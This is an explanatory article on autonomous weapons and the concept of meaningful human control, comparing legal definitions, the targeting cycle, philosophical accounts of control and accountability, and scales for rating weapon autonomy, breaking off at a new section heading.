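# Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapons and How Wargames Test It

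## What autonomous weapons are and why human control became the question

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control is the idea that people must still be able to understand, direct and limit the force such a weapon applies, and answer for it afterwards. Governments have discussed both since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on how much control is enough, and some doubt that "control" is the right word.

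### One attack, told twice

A 2011 doctrine note from the British Ministry of Defence outlines a drone mission. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a small British organisation that works on weapons law, quotes the passage at length. An unmanned aircraft watches an area for one type of target, which the note does not specify. Suppose it is a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The aircraft's sensors detect a vehicle of the right shape, and the aircraft reports it to a supervisor. She looks at the video and sees the truck standing on a farm track with its launch tubes raised and nobody else nearby. She judges that it is a lawful target and authorises a missile.

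Now the same aircraft flies over the same valley with the same missile. Its sensors pick up the same truck, the software matches the readings to its stored description of a launcher, and the aircraft fires the missile without anyone having looked at the video. The last human decision came before take-off, perhaps hours earlier, when someone approved a target description, an area and a period of time.

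The truck burns in both cases, but the responsible person knew different things when she made her last decision. In the first case, she chose a particular truck at a particular place and time, and she would have noticed a school bus pulling up behind it. In the second, she chose a type of target, so a bus would affect the attack only if someone had thought about buses beforehand.

The Ministry called the move from the first version to the second "only a small technical step". It also thought the second attack would be entirely legal, provided someone could show that the controlling system had properly assessed the legal principles. The step is probably small as engineering, but the argument since then has been about its other consequences.

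### Who selects the target

Most definitions follow the second telling. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and does relief work, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC explains that after a person launches or activates the weapon, a strike begins when sensor information fits a generalised "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place. The wording in a position paper, ICRC (2026), covers "one or more targets", so one activation can lead to several strikes.

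A target profile is data, such as a heat signature, a silhouette or a radar pulse, that stands in for the thing the attacker wants to hit. The weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that its software registers a match with the profile; it does not compare one truck with another. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out in a November 2026 explainer. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, long before the current generation of AI.

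American policy uses finer categories. Its terms come from Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense wrote in 2012 and revised in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The definitions here follow the 2023 text, but they may change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive.

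| Category in the 2023 directive | Who selects the target | What an operator can do after activation | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; with a "fire and forget" missile, often nothing | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing before the strike | Off the loop |

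Supervised weapons count as autonomous in this scheme because they do not need an operator to attack, although an operator can override them. Older writing calls them "human-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision had dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

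The semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected and time the shot, as long as she decides which targets to attack. Instead of a single object, she may also select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank.

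That boundary is hard to apply in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis of the pending update, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's selection has become something close to a target profile.

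A second weakness is the word "intended". A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. A homing missile that locks on after launch might fly at some other vehicle in its field of view, and the directive relies on crews' tactics and procedures to make that unlikely. So the category depends partly on how people use the weapon. Just Security makes the same point about newer systems, some of which could carry out a whole attack alone and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict them.

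The loop terms are older shorthand for the human role. A person *in the loop* approves each action, a person *on the loop* supervises and can stop the system, and a person *off the loop*, or out of it, has no part once the system is running. These terms match the American categories only roughly. For example, a swarm is semi-autonomous if an operator gives it a specific tank formation to attack, even though she does not approve each shot. Even with a system that runs off the loop, people wrote the target profile and chose the area.

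Decision-support systems are software that analyses data or recommends targets but does not itself apply force. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so a stand-alone program that produces a list of suggested targets appears to fall outside it, however much the list influences what a crew attacks. The Pentagon relies on this distinction. In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an official states that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The report also describes an unpublished revision of American targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April and which anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

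A small change can also turn a system that advises into one that attacks. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) gives the example of an armed drone under direct human control. If engineers reconfigure it to take targeting or firing instructions from a separate computer, the drone and the computer form a new system, and the paper argues that lawyers should review them as one.

### The steps of an attack

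Militaries break an attack down into a targeting cycle, also known as the kill chain. With the rocket launcher it runs like this:

- **Find.** A sensor picks up something that might be a target, here a large vehicle on a farm track.
- **Fix and track.** Analysts or software pin down where it is and what it is, and keep hold of it if it moves.
- **Target.** Someone or something settles on attacking this vehicle, and on the weapon and the moment.
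- **Engage.** The missile flies and hits.
- **Assess.** Someone checks what the missile struck, whether the launcher still works, and whether to fire again.

The two versions clearly differ only in who or what performs the third step. In both, the aircraft found and tracked the target, and the missile guided itself or was guided in much the same way. A single label for a whole weapon can therefore mislead, because a system may automate four steps and leave only one to a person, and that one may be the step that people care about. The last step also deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if the aircraft carries four missiles and nobody assesses the first strike, the same mistake can happen three more times.

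The ICRC has long singled out what it calls critical functions. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, listed them as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2017 Article 36 was reporting a developing consensus in the CCW around a shorter list, selecting targets and applying force to them. UNIDIR also asked whether people need the same degree of control at every stage, including the intelligence work and analysis of context done well before a weapon is launched, and that question remains unsettled.

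### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapons. Three of its duties matter most here.

*Distinction* requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. In the valley, the attacker must establish that the truck is a launcher and not a crane.

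*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Here, the attacker must weigh the risk to the bus behind the truck against the value of destroying the launcher now. That value depends on the wider battle, which a camera on the aircraft cannot capture. It may be high while the launcher is shelling a town and close to nothing an hour before a ceasefire.

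*Precautions* are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. She must check the target, choose a suitable weapon and moment, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Waiting two minutes for the bus to leave would be a precaution.

The British doctrine note treated whether software could carry out these duties largely as a technical problem. It conceded that distinction and proportionality call for sophisticated judgement and would probably need some form of artificial intelligence, which the Ministry expected in less than fifteen years, a period that has now passed. Article 36's objection never depended on that forecast. Its paper argues that no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement, and that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose to comply. Better target recognition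 will not persuade anyone who accepts this argument, but people who think the law is about outcomes for civilians will want to see error rates and might eventually prefer the machine.

Existing weapons give some support to a middle position. Ships carry guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically, and few people consider them unlawful. Article 36 reports that the usual defence is that the operator understands what triggers the sensor and controls where and for how long the weapon is switched on. An operator who switches it on for a few minutes over open water can make the legal judgements in advance and expect them to hold, but she would be guessing if it ran for six hours over a valley with farms and a road. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes the legal requirement in terms of context-specific human assessments. Context matters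 because the longer a mission lasts and the more area it covers, the less the person who launches the weapon can know about the circumstances of any one strike.

### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

People had talked about human control of weapons for years before 2013, but the word "meaningful" came from a dispute over British policy that year. On 26 March a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The Ministry's own doctrine note was consistent with this promise if setting a few parameters before take-off counted as control, but Article 36 thought that such a loose definition made the promise close to worthless. In a paper, it asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to spell out what that involves. Article 36's *Campaigners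 say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013) records that the paper came out on 23 April, when the group was hosting the London launch of the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

The word "meaningful" rules out two kinds of token involvement. In one, a person sets the mission's limits and then takes no further part. In the other, a person only presses a button when a computer prompts her, which Article 36 (2015) insisted is not enough. The less famous half of the phrase, "over individual attacks", is just as important. Under the 2013 paper's definition, an attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings. The paper also made a first attempt at listing the requirements for meaningful control, and rival lists soon followed.

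UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control" and reports that many states welcomed it at the first CCW expert meeting in May 2014, while others wanted more study. The term appealed to diplomats because talks about autonomous weapons kept running into the problem of defining them. A definition determines whose weapons come under discussion, and some governments preferred wording under which autonomous weapons "do not exist yet", which excluded everything they already owned. Article 36 wrote in 2017 that describing the control people must keep is a very different challenge from defining a technology. It does not require forecasting what software will be able to do in ten years, and delegates without technical training can take part.

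The phrase also let governments agree while meaning different things. UNIDIR pointed out at the time that some would take control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision, while others would take it to mean a well-designed, predictable system, without anyone approving individual attacks. The United States has avoided the phrase. Its directive refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has told the UN that a focus on control would obscure the real difficulties, since a computer may perform some functions better than a person. The legal scholar Masoud Zamani quotes that objection in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) and concludes that the concept has yet to yield a clear, enforceable standard. He also criticizes the 2013 paper for using the phrase both as a duty on states and as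 a threshold for banning weapons. This criticism seems weaker, because a duty to keep control is compatible with a ban on weapons that make control impossible. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, since Article 36 itself calls the phrase a placeholder.

UNIDIR answered that treaties often leave central terms, such as "unnecessary suffering", undefined. An undefined term may be good enough for diplomats, who in November 2026 gave themselves two more years to work on an instrument without deciding whether it will be binding. But it is of little use to the supervisor or to the official who has to approve the aircraft she works with. They need conditions that specify what she must know, what she must be able to do, and what she will answer for. They also need a way to describe which steps of the attack the system performs and which it leaves to her, and a test of whether the conditions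 hold once the system is in use.

Article 36 began developing such a test in 2017 with a list of questions for the lawyers and engineers who review new weapons. The questions include whether a commander can understand the place where the force will fall, whether the area and period are narrow enough for her to foresee what might happen there, and whether she can switch the system off once it is running. For the launcher mission, a reviewer might answer yes to all of them from the design documents. But the reviewer could not tell from those documents whether a tired supervisor with forty contacts on her screen and a minute for each would notice the bus. One way to find out is to put people in her role in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which they make the decisions and face the consequences.

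## What makes human control meaningful

The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* reproduces Article 36's first list of three requirements. First, the people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The third requirement is accountability. Most later accounts keep some version of all three, but they differ over what to add and, above all, over how long before the strike a person may gather the information and take the action.

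### Lists of conditions

Roff and Moyes (2016) give a longer list of requirements in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for CCW delegates. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should fail gracefully, and its users should be able to find out what goals it is pursuing and why it acted as it did. The user also needs accurate information about the intended outcome, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate. She must launch it while that information is still relevant, and there must be some potential for timely intervention afterwards. Both individuals and the organisations that build and supply the weapon must know beforehand that they will answer for what they do or fail to do.

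Roff and Moyes allow intervention by another system or process as well as by a person, and "timely" intervention can mean anything from picoseconds to days. They also point out that a predictable machine does not guarantee a predictable outcome. A munition may dive on every radar signal that fits its profile, as designed, and its user may still not know what is next to the radar.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, had proposed a shorter list in 2015, closer to what armed forces already try to do. Under their list, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, and its users' training, must be good enough for control to work in practice. The list does not require that anyone be able to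 stop the weapon after launch.

Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, tried to merge the dozens of such lists in circulation. For *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he collected statements that governments, campaigners and scholars made between 2013 and 2021 about what contributes to meaningful control. He sorted them into five elements, in the order a commander would encounter them. His central figure is the "Deployer", whoever decides to use the weapon.

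A commander first needs *awareness*, which means understanding the weapon, the place, and how the two will affect each other, including what the enemy might do to fool the sensors. Kwik retells an old story, which may never have happened, about a neural network that seemed to separate friendly tanks from enemy ones with great accuracy but was actually separating sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A commander who knew only the accuracy figure would have had no useful awareness.

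The next step is *weaponeering*, the military term for matching a weapon to a target. Here the Deployer can decide not to use the autonomous weapon, which Kwik considers the most powerful control she has. If she does use it, she applies *context control* by limiting the mission, such as its area, duration or type of target. Awareness and limits together allow *prediction*, and all of these lead to *accountability*. Then she assesses the strike and the cycle starts again. Few of Kwik's sources mentioned assessment, but he added it because military planning obviously includes it.

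The ordering explains how one element can make up for another. A commander who finds a weapon's software hard to understand can restrict its use more tightly. But some of the lawyers Kwik quotes seem to go too far when they claim that full freedom to decide whether to use a system may fully compensate for not understanding its effects. Someone who doesn't understand the effects can't tell which missions to refuse, though she could refuse them all.

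Kwik gave every statement equal weight, whoever made it, so his five elements are good evidence of what people in the debate agree on but weaker evidence of what control requires. A whole field can overlook something, as it did with assessment, which is nearly absent from eight years of proposals.

### What the person is there to do

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, begin with three reasons for keeping a person involved. Each reason implies a role for that person.

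A human operator acts as a fail-safe, because software makes different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could therefore outperform soldiers on average and still make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have caught. The operator is also what Amoroso and Tamburrini call an "accountability attractor". A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so if a weapon chooses a target and nobody foresaw that choice, it may kill civilians in a way that would be criminal for a soldier, yet no court could convict anyone. They don't think compensation from the state fills this gap, because paying for damage is different from condemning a person for a crime. Lastly, the operator is a moral agent, and in their view a decision to kill has to come from someone who can recognise the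 victim as a person.

These roles rest on different kinds of argument. Whether a person works as a fail-safe is an empirical question, and if she approves the machine's mistakes or adds her own, this reason for including her disappears. Error rates can't settle the argument from moral agency. The philosopher Susanne Burri rejects that argument on other grounds. She thinks a robot that follows its programming is no more disrespectful to an enemy soldier than a lion is to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that her view reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether he is a legitimate target. Readers who think the law already permits killing him on that basis will probably side with Burri.

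Amoroso and Tamburrini want every control arrangement to fulfil all three roles, but they don't think every weapon needs the same arrangement. By default a person would choose the target, but states could agree on exceptions, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven complained in 2018 that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of meaningful human control. They took one from the philosophy of free will, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had described "guidance control". Roughly, a person controls an action if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has guidance control, but a sleepwalker at the wheel doesn't, even if he stays in his lane.

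The idea becomes two conditions when applied to machines. Wood (2026), a military ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, quotes both in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* but disputes the conclusions the pair drew from them.

*Tracking* requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", so its behaviour should change if those reasons change. These reasons include plain facts that matter morally, such as whether an object is a tank.

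*Tracing* requires that the system's actions can be traced back to "a proper moral understanding" in at least one of the people involved. That person must have understood what the system could do and what was at stake, so that she can answer for its actions.

A system can meet either condition without the other. An engineer who lays a minefield may fully understand what mines do, so the explosions trace back to her, but the mines do not respond to any reasons. Conversely, a drone could reliably recognise hospitals and turn away from them, even though nobody in the army using it understands how it does this or when it might stop doing so.

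### One munition and several verdicts

At 14:00 a commander launches a munition at a 200-square-kilometre strip of coast. Reconnaissance has found a truck-mounted air-defence radar on a bare hill there, and the strip also contains a town with a hospital. The munition circles, listens for radar pulses that match its stored profile, and dives on the source. It has no link to its user and can search for two and a half hours, the endurance that Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, reports for Israel's Harpy in *Taming Killer Robots* (2019). The radar is off when the munition arrives. The radar's crew then drives down from the hill, parks beside the hospital and switches the radar on at 15:20, and the munition hits it.

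Tracking fails here because the hospital was an excellent reason to hold off and the munition could not detect it. If the radar had stayed on the hill, it would be less clear whether tracking failed. The munition would have done what the commander's reasons recommended, but it would have done the same beside the hospital, so one could say it matched her reasons by luck. One could also say that on a bare hill the only relevant reason is whether the object is an enemy radar, and the munition does respond to that. The answer depends on how broadly one defines "the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons fail tracking because they cannot follow the reasoning the law requires and cannot adapt to everything morally relevant in their surroundings.

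Tracing depends on what the commander knew at 14:00. If she knew that the munition couldn't recognise a hospital, that there was one in the strip, and that truck-mounted radars move, the strike traces back to her, and she can be asked why she accepted the risk. A commander can satisfy tracing and still have done something terrible. If instead a badly written briefing led her to believe that the munition avoids medical buildings, the strike doesn't trace to her, though it may trace to whoever approved the briefing.

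The conditions that Roff and Moyes set give an answer that changes during the flight:

| Condition | At launch, 14:00 | At the strike, 15:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable technology | Met | The machine did as expected, but the outcome surprised its user |
| Accurate information on aim, weapon and context | Met | The commander's picture is more than an hour out of date |
| Timely action and potential for intervention | Launch was timely | Nobody and nothing could intervene |
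| Accountability | The commander | The commander, who may plead that she could not have known |

The attack probably passes the Horowitz and Scharre list. If the commander was trained, understood the munition and had good grounds at 14:00 for thinking the attack lawful, the move to the hospital does not undo her decision. The strike therefore fails tracking, passes tracing if she was well informed, probably passes this checklist and fails parts of another. The results differ mostly because the tests apply at different times. Tracing and the Horowitz and Scharre list concern the commander when she decides, while tracking concerns the weapon when it strikes.

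### Must a person judge each attack as it happens?

When Kwik merged the lists, he could usually add an element that some sources had left out, because nobody objected to it. The exception was what he calls "linked control", a live connection through which an operator watches the weapon and can intervene. One scholar he quotes insists that "humans must participate in decision-making in real time". Others deny that the law requires this, and Kwik counts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven among them. They have a low opinion of autonomous weapons, but on their theory a live link is worth little if the operator doesn't understand what she is looking at. Kwik kept linked control in his framework but warned that it is disputed.

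Roff and Moyes make a legal case for having people judge every attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) puts the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that its drafters expected people to judge each attack individually, at the tactical level, close to the fighting. On this reading, a general's order to clear the coast of radars would not count as control over each strike, and a weapon could not go from one attack to the next until a person had ordered it to.

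Some advocates of meaningful human control worry that the word "attack" could be interpreted too broadly. If an army could describe a week of searching across a province as one attack, a single approval on the first morning would satisfy the duty of human control for everything that followed. For the same reason, they don't accept the common reply that autonomous weapons simply have to comply with existing law, since the law's terms can expand to fit the new technology and make compliance easy.

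This position is less strict than requiring a person to approve every shot. Like Article 36's 2013 paper, Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can cover several objects. They admit that no rule sets how close together the objects must be or how long an attack may last. A person who judges an attack properly and then launches a weapon could satisfy them, provided her information is still good and something can intervene if it isn't. They leave open whether a search of 200 square kilometres for two and a half hours is still one attack.

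Wood thinks any demand for direct control over individual attacks is effectively a ban. It would rule out anti-missile systems that have to react faster than a person can. It might even rule out ordinary munitions that release several warheads over an area, because each warhead could count as a separate attack and the crew cannot know at release what will lie under each one. He also argues that campaigners misread the word "attack" when they apply it to each strike, because in the law of war it can mean a larger combined effort.

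The objection succeeds against anyone who wants a person involved in real time for every weapon, but it is weaker against Roff and Moyes, who already allow an attack to have many parts. An agreed exception of the kind Amoroso and Tamburrini propose can also deal with the missile-defence example, and it is a smaller change than Wood suggests is needed. We can infer little about hunting for a truck near a town from a case of intercepting a missile over the sea.

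Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the example of Brimstone, a British anti-armour missile. An early version searched for targets inside a box that the operator had drawn. The rules of engagement for Afghanistan did not allow this, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify its missiles so that a person could pick out the target with a laser. The air force had a strong incentive to keep a working weapon, yet it found limits set beforehand insufficient in Afghanistan. This one case doesn't prove that such limits are never enough, since the same missile might be acceptable against a tank column in a desert.

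### Control as an extension of the will

Wood's positive argument, first published online in November 2025, is the most developed defence of weapons that nobody supervises. It starts from the claim that machines run processes and don't decide anything. Wood therefore considers complaints about machines "deciding who lives and dies" confused, and he thinks it is more useful to ask whose will the process carries out.

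People shape that process before launch by choosing the hardware, setting the place and time, and defining what counts as a target. Each choice removes some possible outcomes. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or sends it at night when farmers are in bed. Once she has narrowed the possibilities enough to foresee reasonably well what the weapon will do, it is a "will-extending" system, and she controls it even though she can no longer reach it. In terms Wood borrows from Sean Welsh, a person needs to be in the "policy loop", where people write the rules the weapon follows, as distinct from the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them.

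Wood compares the user of a weapon that still hits a bulldozer to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting. The soldier knows that civilians may be inside. If they are, he was unlucky or acted wrongly, but nobody would conclude that he had no control over the grenade.

The opposite is a "will-offloading" system, and Wood's main example is decision-support software. An analyst who approves targets from a computer's list is in the loop for every strike. But if she has stopped forming her own view, perhaps because of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), she controls nothing. A commander who thought hard about a mission, launched the weapon and then left may have more control than she does. Wood doesn't claim that all such software has this effect, but he is surely right that being present is not the same as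 having control.

Wood also argues against requiring a system to track moral reasons. In his example, he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague whose illness makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to visit. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason to turn the heat up, yet nobody would say that Wood has lost control of it. Even if he could adjust it only in the early morning and didn't, he would merely have been forgetful. Likewise, he argues, international law requires people to use weapons properly, but nowhere requires a weapon to track reasons.

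The early-morning thermostat is a doubtful case of control. Wood controlled the temperature at eight, but it would be strange for him to say that he still controls it at three in the afternoon, when the dial is locked and his colleague is shivering.

The radar munition raises the same difficulty with more at stake. Wood has a good answer in the version with the hospital. The commander knew that truck-mounted radars move, and she took the risk. If the risk was unreasonable, she broke her duty to take precautions and is to blame. This is arguably more useful than the verdict from tracking, which condemns only the munition.

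In another version of the story, the radar stays on its hill with nobody but its crew nearby. At 15:00 the two sides announce a ceasefire, and at 15:20 the crew switches the radar on for a routine check. The munition destroys it. The munition has worked perfectly, hitting the right kind of target in the right area within the permitted time. But it has acted on what the commander wanted at 14:00, and since the ceasefire she has wanted the radar left alone.

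Wood could reply that other projectiles, such as artillery shells, can't be recalled either, but a shell is in the air for only a minute or two, and commanders rarely learn anything decisive in that time. Wood accepts that a longer gap between release and impact requires greater precautions. Calling a system "will-extending" therefore doesn't settle whether it is under control. That also depends on how long the user's reasons are likely to last, which depends on the surrounding war as much as on the munition.

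Another philosopher, Johannes Himmelreich, defines control more exactly. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. If the outcome is "the radar is destroyed and the hospital is unharmed", her order at 14:00 brings it about in every situation where the radar stays on the hill, but fails in those where the radar moves into town. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that she must have good reason to believe that the real situation resembles the one she has in mind. Her confidence in this ought to fall as the hours pass and as more people, vehicles and other weapons enter the area. A ten-minute flight to an isolated hill could pass this test, but a flight of two and a half hours over a strip with a town in it looks much harder to justify.

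Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably agree with Wood about many individual missions. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept limits set at launch as sufficient control, except where space and time are so tight that the choice of target still reliably traces back to a person. Wood also wants narrow limits, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. The two sides disagree about doubtful missions. Wood assumes that the people using the weapon are competent and acting in good faith. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid a doubtful mission until states had agreed to allow missions of that kind.

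Wood's account also leaves it unclear what "meaningful" means. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun and is using it criminally, but elsewhere he says that control depends on being able to foresee the outcome reasonably well. These statements are consistent only if he means control over the weapon, not over what it hits. Article 36, however, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe control over attacks, and so was concerned with what the weapon hits.

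Another question is who is accountable for the hospital. Kwik thinks that his five elements close the accountability gap. The commander's awareness and prediction establish the knowledge that a court would look for, and her choice of weapon and limits is the act that caused the harm. This works well against a careless commander, but less well if she did everything right and the munition did something that nobody had foreseen. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that the manufacturer, the programmers and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon can then each point to their own small part. Perhaps some of these cases are accidents with no culprit, which happen with older weapons too. Roff has suggested a middle course for the near term, treating such weapons like the sea mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train or look after the animal has neglected a duty, even if she could not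 have predicted what it did that day.

### Is the phrase too vague to apply?

Applying the standard to one munition produces four different answers, which is a problem. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a blog post from when the phrase "meaningful human control" was most popular, describes the lack of any agreement on its meaning as a trade-off for its broad support, and warns that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase would become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement".

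Cook recommends adopting meaningful human control anyway. He doesn't think autonomous weapons are illegal in themselves, but he doubts that existing law covers the risks they bring, which include speed, coding errors, hacking, and interactions between complex programs. His example is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes. According to American regulators, a program sold in twenty minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and high-speed trading programs then reacted to it and to one another. Other investigators blamed a trader in London, and people were still arguing about the cause seven years later. Weapons that behaved like this could start a battle nobody wanted without breaking any rule on distinction or proportionality that anyone had thought to apply beforehand.

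To make the standard usable, Cook proposes judging each system by time, geography and discernment. A reviewer can put numbers on time and geography, such as two and a half hours and 200 square kilometres. Discernment will be harder to agree on, and it is the weakest criterion for the munition that cannot distinguish a hill from a hospital.

Others prefer to speak of judgement rather than control. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of decisions made over a weapon's life. Developers choose the training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders decide where, when and against what to use the weapon. Operators guide, watch and stop it, but they may have the least control because they get tired and the machine acts quickly. Governments should therefore specify who exercises judgement, when and how.

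For the radar munition, this is better than asking whether anyone was in the loop, because it includes the engineer who made the radar pulse the only cue and gives most weight to the commander who drew the strip. But "judgement" is no more precise than "control". The engineer used judgement when she chose the sensor, but she knew nothing about this hospital. If everyone involved exercises a little judgement, an army can claim that the total was sufficient even though no one considered whether this strike should happen.

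Defenders of the phrase have a better answer, which extends UNIDIR's point about undefined treaty terms. They argue that such terms gain meaning through practice. Nobody can say in advance exactly what "reasonable" care requires of a driver, but courts have applied the word to so many accidents that drivers know they mustn't follow a lorry at two metres on a motorway. Military law uses the same standard, and Kwik judges his Deployer by what one would expect of a reasonable officer in her position. One of the critics he quotes complains that talk of human control adds little substance, but even this critic says that will last only until states agree on its content or "develop law through practice".

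"Reasonable" acquired its content because courts published thousands of decisions, with facts that anyone could check and a losing side that had every reason to argue. "Meaningful" lacks a comparable public record, since armed forces mostly review weapons in private and few targeting decisions ever reach a judge. Practice can also weaken a standard. If armies send munitions on slightly longer searches every year and nobody objects, "meaningful" will come to require very little. Roff and Moyes feared the same thing for the word "attack". To prevent this, someone outside the unit that fired has to compare real or simulated decisions with the standard and publish the result.

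## How the autonomy of a targeting system is mapped

To judge a weapon against any standard of human control, a reviewer must first describe what the weapon does by itself. Engineers and officials have tried using one number for the whole system, a separate rating for each function, and a grid that follows the steps of an attack. The more detailed descriptions are more useful, but even the grid can give the same result for two missions in which an operator has very different amounts of control, because control also depends on where the weapon flies and for how long.

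### One number for the whole system

The best-known scale, by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels. Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume from about 2015, reproduces it along with several later ones. Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, proposed a shorter scale for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* adopts Sharkey's scale with small changes to the last two levels. The table pairs the two scales, though the match is approximate.

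| Sheridan and Verplank | Sharkey, as modified |
|---|---|
| 1. The person does everything | 1. A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2. The computer lists all the options | 2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses |
| 3. It narrows them to a few | 2 |
| 4. It suggests one | 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve |
| 5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves | 3 |
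| 6. It acts unless the person vetoes within a set time | 4. A program selects and attacks, and a supervisor can override or abort |
| 7. It acts, then always informs the person | 5. A program selects and attacks without further human involvement |
| 8. It acts, and informs her only if she asks | 5 |
| 9. It acts, and the program determines whether to inform her | 5 |
| 10. It acts and ignores the person | 5 |

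The numbers only rank the levels. Level 6 isn't twice as autonomous as level 3, and the step from 1 to 2 needn't be as large as the step from 7 to 8. The longer scale also shifts from who makes the decision, at levels 2 to 4, to how the computer carries it out, at levels 5 to 9. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. That information may matter a great deal to someone running a chemical plant, but a weapon's operator would receive it only after the missile had hit something.

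Sharkey's scale suits weapons better because it focuses on selecting and attacking targets, but it does not cover how the program generated its candidate targets.

There are also too many scales, and they define the same level differently. At level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer only suggests an action. On Sharkey's, the weapon attacks while a person watches. On the engineer Clough's scale for drones, the aircraft adapts to faults and unexpected events. In 2004, a NATO industry group reserved level 4 for systems that learn and can rewrite some of their own rules. According to Williams and Scharre, such disagreements led the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, to recommend in 2012 that people stop using levels of autonomy.

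Agreeing on one scale would not help with a system that finds targets automatically but needs a person's approval to fire. The aircraft that found a rocket launcher in the valley, for example, reported it and waited for a supervisor to approve the missile. On the ten-level scale, its search is at level 7 and its firing at level 5. The average is level 6, which describes an aircraft that fires unless someone vetoes the shot in time, but this aircraft fires only after a supervisor approves.

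### A rating for each function

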